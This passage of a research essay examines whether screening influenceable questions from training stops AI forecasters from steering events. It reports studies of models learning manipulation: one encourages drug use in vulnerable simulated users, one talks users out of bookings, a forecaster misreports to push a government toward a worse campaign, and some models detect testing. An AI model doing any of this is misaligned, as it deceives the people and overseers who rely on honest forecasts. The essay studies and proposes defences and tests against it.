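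Levy's experiments showed that chance can also affect training, so the developer should train each version at least three times. Chandak and colleagues estimate that their final training run took about 1,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Twelve runs of that size would take 12,000 hours, less than the 20,000 they used for their whole project, so an academic group could run the experiment. If the screened model did worse only on elections, the developer could try to recover election questions without loosening the screen for everything else.

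## Whether screening is enough, and other uses for flagged questions

Losing some forecasting skill would be a fair price if screening reliably produced forecasters that don't try to influence events. The argument that it would has five steps:

1. A forecaster's reward depends on how events turn out.
2. Influencing an event can raise that reward only on influenceable questions.
3. The screen removes influenceable questions from training.
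4. Training therefore never rewards influence.
5. A forecaster trained this way will therefore not seek influence when people read its forecasts.

A developer can come close to making the first four true. The fifth, the weakest part of the argument, is a prediction about how a model will behave in situations left out of its training.

### What training rewards

A model's reward can depend on its own later forecasts as well as on events. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get long-range forecasts without waiting months to reward the model. In August the model predicts what it will say in later months about a November election. Its reward depends on how well this prediction matches its September answer, and only the October forecast is rewarded based on the election result. A published August forecast could score better by influencing the September one, even if it had no effect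 on the election. A screen that checked only whether a forecast could affect the election would miss this.

A forecast on one question can also improve the forecaster's accuracy on another. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the model's guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Neither number depends on its own forecast, so a screen applied to one question at a time would pass both.

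Models trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to guess badly on one number to make the other easier to guess. Selecting models by their results had rewarded this influence, even though the scoring formula had not changed.

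A forecasting company would do the same if it kept whichever forecasting model had the best published record, even if it had trained all its models on screened questions. It can avoid this by comparing the models on unpublished forecasts, but customers may still choose between companies by their published records. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists population-based training and economic competition among the ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without being trained to.

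The screen will also miss some influenceable questions, and an experiment with chatbots suggests that even a small share can matter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, 2% of the users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encourage them, while giving the others suitable advice. A model is probably less likely to learn to influence outcomes from forecasting, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement immediately, while a forecast's effect on an event is usually weak and hard to distinguish from chance.

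Williams and colleagues also had another model veto harmful conversations before they were used for training. This often helped, but in a booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. An influence screen has an advantage over that filter because it judges questions before the model answers them, so the model can't adapt its answers to get past the screen.

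### From no reward to no steering

If the screen works perfectly and the developer never selects models by their published records, training neither rewards nor penalises influence over outcomes.

One forecaster might report the probability it expects the event to have once the forecast is out, while a second reports whichever number it expects to score best. On a question about an earthquake they give the same answer, because under a proper scoring rule the honest probability has the best expected score. A perfectly screened training set contains only questions like this, so training rewards the two forecasters equally. They give different answers only when people read their forecasts. In the earlier example with an underlying probability of 0.3 and an influence slope of 0.6, the first forecaster would publish 0.3 and the second would publish 0.

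Hudson names this as another route to influence, since a model trained only on historical data may steer events once it is deployed where it knows it can. The two forecasters earn the same reward on screened questions, so the reward alone doesn't settle which one training will produce. One reason to expect the honest one is that estimating a probability and reporting it earns full reward on every screened question, so comparing the likely scores of different forecasts is extra work with no benefit. But developers start from language models that have already had other training, often with rewards for passing tests. If that training taught a model to look for whatever scores best, screening the forecasting questions won't remove the habit.

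Hudson's experiments bear on this indirectly. Small models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. When training rewarded the models for their effect on that choice, they became better at predicting the result of the chosen action. Their predictions for the actions overall improved early on but then got worse. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving sooner.

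Hudson then took models that had learned to steer and removed the reward for influence, which is similar to training them only on historical events. They steered less, but the change was slower and smaller than under a method that made forecasters compete. Screening may therefore be a weak way to correct a model that already steers. In another check, training the models on historical data first made no major difference, so early training on safe questions may give little protection if later training rewards influence. None of these experiments trained a model only on safe questions and then tested it on questions where its forecasts could change the outcome, which is the case that the last step of the argument concerns.

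Even a model that never seeks influence can do harm. Arun imagines several AI companies that ask a forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides not to be the only slow one, and speeds up too. The forecast was accurate, but a forecast of caution might also have been accurate. Screening gives a forecaster no rule for choosing between the two forecasts.

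### Consequence-invariant training

LawZero is more optimistic about training that ignores consequences. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. Like the player, an AI whose predictions people read can make its predictions come true. LawZero argues that if training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, the predictor has no reason to alter them to bring those consequences about.

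Bengio and colleagues, who set out the theory behind this design, call such training consequence-invariant. Their informal requirement covers the training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing between saved versions. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. For example, choosing the saved version with the best published record would break this requirement.

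The formal requirement uses symmetry. Take a relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities the system started with. Write σQ for the predictor Q with its answers relabelled to match. An objective J is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such relabelling, and each training update must also be as likely after relabelling as before. If two futures are interchangeable in this sense, training can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of them instead of the other.

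Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves left or right at random, where publishing a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't pull the counter towards +5 from every position, because it would have to pull equally towards −5 from the mirrored positions. But it could still pull the counter towards zero, which stays the same when left and right are swapped.

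By the same reasoning, this symmetry would let the predictor push the counter outwards on both sides. This matters for forecasting because forecasts of predictable events get better Brier scores whichever way the events turn out, so a preference for predictability applies equally to left and right. The informal requirement clearly forbids rewarding such influence. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the informal and formal requirements to future work, and acknowledge that the formal one is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

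LawZero's approach is to fix the dataset before training begins, rather than sort questions by whether a forecast could influence their outcomes. People's later reactions to the predictor's answers can enter only a new dataset for a later training run. LawZero also suggests adding small, artificial cases of influence to the data, so that the predictor learns what releasing a forecast does. A screen would remove such cases. By this standard, a developer with a fixed set of resolved questions may gain more from keeping questions about elections than from deleting them.

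The theory also depends on conditions that current forecasters don't meet. The training objective must have a unique best answer, which is the honest probability given the data and the starting assumptions. The data must separate established facts from what people have merely said, so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate people with goals of their own. For the same reason, the design does not start from an ordinary pretrained language model, but Chandak and colleagues started from Qwen3 and Mantic from gpt-oss-120b.

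The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. But the theorem doesn't establish that either number is small, and neither can be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a predictor has to make 10,000 separate mistakes in the same direction. A forecast that starts a bank run might need to be wrong only once, so this argument gives little reason to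 expect a small R for harms caused by a forecast's influence.

LawZero's and Hudson's arguments are compatible. Training without rewards for influence doesn't directly encourage a model to steer outcomes, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid steering them either. Screening should make steering less likely than live training on published forecasts would, but a developer would still need to test for steering.

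### Training on flagged questions later, or with less weight

Withholding forecasts until the questions resolve would prevent nearly all influence but make the forecasts useless to anyone who wanted them in advance. Developers who publish forecasts can still get some value from flagged questions without training on them live.

One option is to wait until the flagged questions have resolved and then train on them. The only direct drawback is the delay, but any forecasts the company published earlier may already have shaped the outcomes. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes this loop, in which a deployed model shapes the data for its successor, and the successor then shapes the next set of data.

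Suppose an early model published a forecast of 0 for many similar questions, each with an underlying probability of 0.3 and a slope of 0.6. The events would happen 12% of the time. A successor trained on those outcomes would publish 0.12, which would raise the rate to about 19%. A third model would publish 0.19 and raise it to about 24%. The error shrinks by 40% each time, so the forecasts move back towards 0.3. With a slope above 1, the error would grow. In the earlier bank-run example, a first forecast slightly above 0.6 would lead later models towards 0.9.

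In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a related danger, in which the people in the training data react to predictions differently from everyone else. In the worst case, their reactions make the predictions look right while the wider population's reactions make them wrong. A forecaster could then look accurate among its first subscribers but be inaccurate for the wider public. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, though it also shows that retraining on distorted data can improve the guarantees. The simplest precaution is to leave out any question on which the company's own forecasts were public before the question resolved.

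Another option is to keep flagged questions in live training but give them less weight. This takes little effort and preserves some practice on every subject, but multiplying a score by 0.1 doesn't change which forecast scores best. With a slope of 0.6, the gain from publishing 0 instead of 0.3 falls from 0.09 to 0.009, and the best answer is still 0. As with missed questions, much depends on whether the model can distinguish the questions it can influence. If it can, the lower weight may only slow the learning. Williams and colleagues tried something comparable by mixing ordinary safety examples into their training data. These did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

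The standard version of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, which cancels any weight a developer has applied to all the rewards for a question. The developer has to apply the weight to the resulting update instead.

### Asking what would happen under each decision

Some flagged questions become safe to ask if the forecast is conditional on a decision. For example, a developer can split "Will the outbreak end by June?" into two questions, one assuming the government starts a vaccination campaign and one assuming it doesn't. If the forecast can affect the outbreak only through that decision, the probability in each case doesn't depend on what the forecaster says.

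This works best when one person or body makes the important choice. A central bank's decision on an emergency loan would not be enough to make a bank-run question safe, because depositors may also react directly to the forecast. Past data can also mislead. Central banks tend to lend to banks in trouble, so banks that receive loans may fail more often even if the loans help.

In live training, an ordinary score can also reward a forecaster for manipulating the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a numerical example, retold here with two vaccination campaigns. Campaign A has a 50% chance of ending an outbreak and campaign B has a 25% chance. The government picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25, the government picks A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster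 instead reports 0.2 for A, the government picks B. The forecast for B is accurate, and its expected score is about 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The government never tries A, so the lie goes undetected, and the chance of ending the outbreak has halved.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't avoid this problem in general, and they examine three remedies:

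- The developer can reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Somebody then has to put a value on every outcome, and the forecaster is trained to care about results, which is what consequence-invariant training forbids.
- The developer can adjust the score for how unpredictable the outcome was. Estimating this for the Brier score takes at least two outcomes for each decision under the same forecast, and a particular bank usually fails only once.
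- The government can choose at random with known probabilities, and the developer can give more weight to results from unlikely choices. If the government picks B one time in ten, each result from B counts ten times. Few governments would agree to pick the worse campaign on purpose.

These problems don't arise when the decision has already been made. A developer can therefore train on conditional questions about past decisions, though only those whose condition came true have an answer.

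### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes to fix conditional forecasts by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's reward is the average Brier score of its rivals minus its own. The rewards always add up to zero, so steering the government towards a more predictable choice lowers everyone's Brier score equally and leaves their rewards unchanged.

In the example of the two campaigns, suppose that two forecasters both report 0.25 for campaign B, and that the government believes the more hopeful forecast for each campaign.

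| Forecasts for campaign A | Campaign chosen | Expected Brier scores | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.5 | A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| First says 0.2, second says 0.5 | A | 0.34 and 0.25 | −0.09 and +0.09 |
| Both say 0.2 | B | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0 and 0 |

A forecaster that lies alone loses 0.09. If both lie, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth instead, so lying together is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In the experiments with eight actions, models trained this way did not learn to steer, and their accuracy kept improving for all the actions.

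The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A rival that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting its score changes no incentives. If the government learned to ignore that rival, the better-informed forecaster would again gain by steering the government towards campaign B. Hudson partly tested the effect of differences between forecasters by having the same model make two slightly different predictions, and found no dishonesty, but two companies' forecasters could differ much more. The method also requires a decision-maker who follows a suitable rule, so it can't be used for most elections and bank runs.

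GRPO already does something similar, because subtracting the group's average reward is the same as subtracting the rivals' average, apart from a constant factor. This is why GRPO rewarded so little of the influence in the earlier example. Hudson's guarantee still doesn't apply to GRPO, because it covers conditional forecasts and a decision-maker who sees all of them. A developer using GRPO would probably publish only one answer.

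### Keeping flagged questions as a test

Many flagged questions may be most useful if they are kept out of training and used to check whether the model shades its forecasts. For each question, the developer asks for a forecast to publish, then asks in a separate conversation how likely the event would be if that number were published. An honest forecaster's two answers should agree. Bengio and colleagues' system uses the same condition when it looks for a number to release. In the example with a slope of 0.6, a model seeking the best score would publish 0 but put the event's chance at 0.12.

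The test is easy to run because nobody has to publish anything or wait for an outcome. It could also detect fairly small distortions. With a slope of 0.1 instead, the two answers would differ by 2.25 percentage points. If each of the model's answers had a random error of 5 percentage points, about 40 such questions would be enough for the average gap to be twice its standard error. The developer should also check the direction of the gaps, since a model that merely misjudges its influence would not consistently err in the direction that improves its score.

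A developer could add invented questions that state exactly how the forecast will affect the event. Like the small tests that Krueger and colleagues built, these questions have a known honest answer. However, a model may treat them as puzzles and behave differently on real questions.

A good result would be reassuring but not conclusive. A model could pass by always choosing the more alarming of two accurate forecasts, so the developer should also record which forecast it picks when several would be accurate. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that only models with more than 60% accuracy exploited their influence over readers, so a pass by one model is weak evidence that a stronger successor would pass. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

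General safety tests are a poor substitute for a test for steering. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with a user group in which 2% were vulnerable behaved badly only with those users, so it scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A test for steering therefore needs questions from every category the screen flags, and a sample of the questions it passes. The developer should also avoid training on the failures, since the model might learn to make its two answers agree without publishing more honest forecasts.
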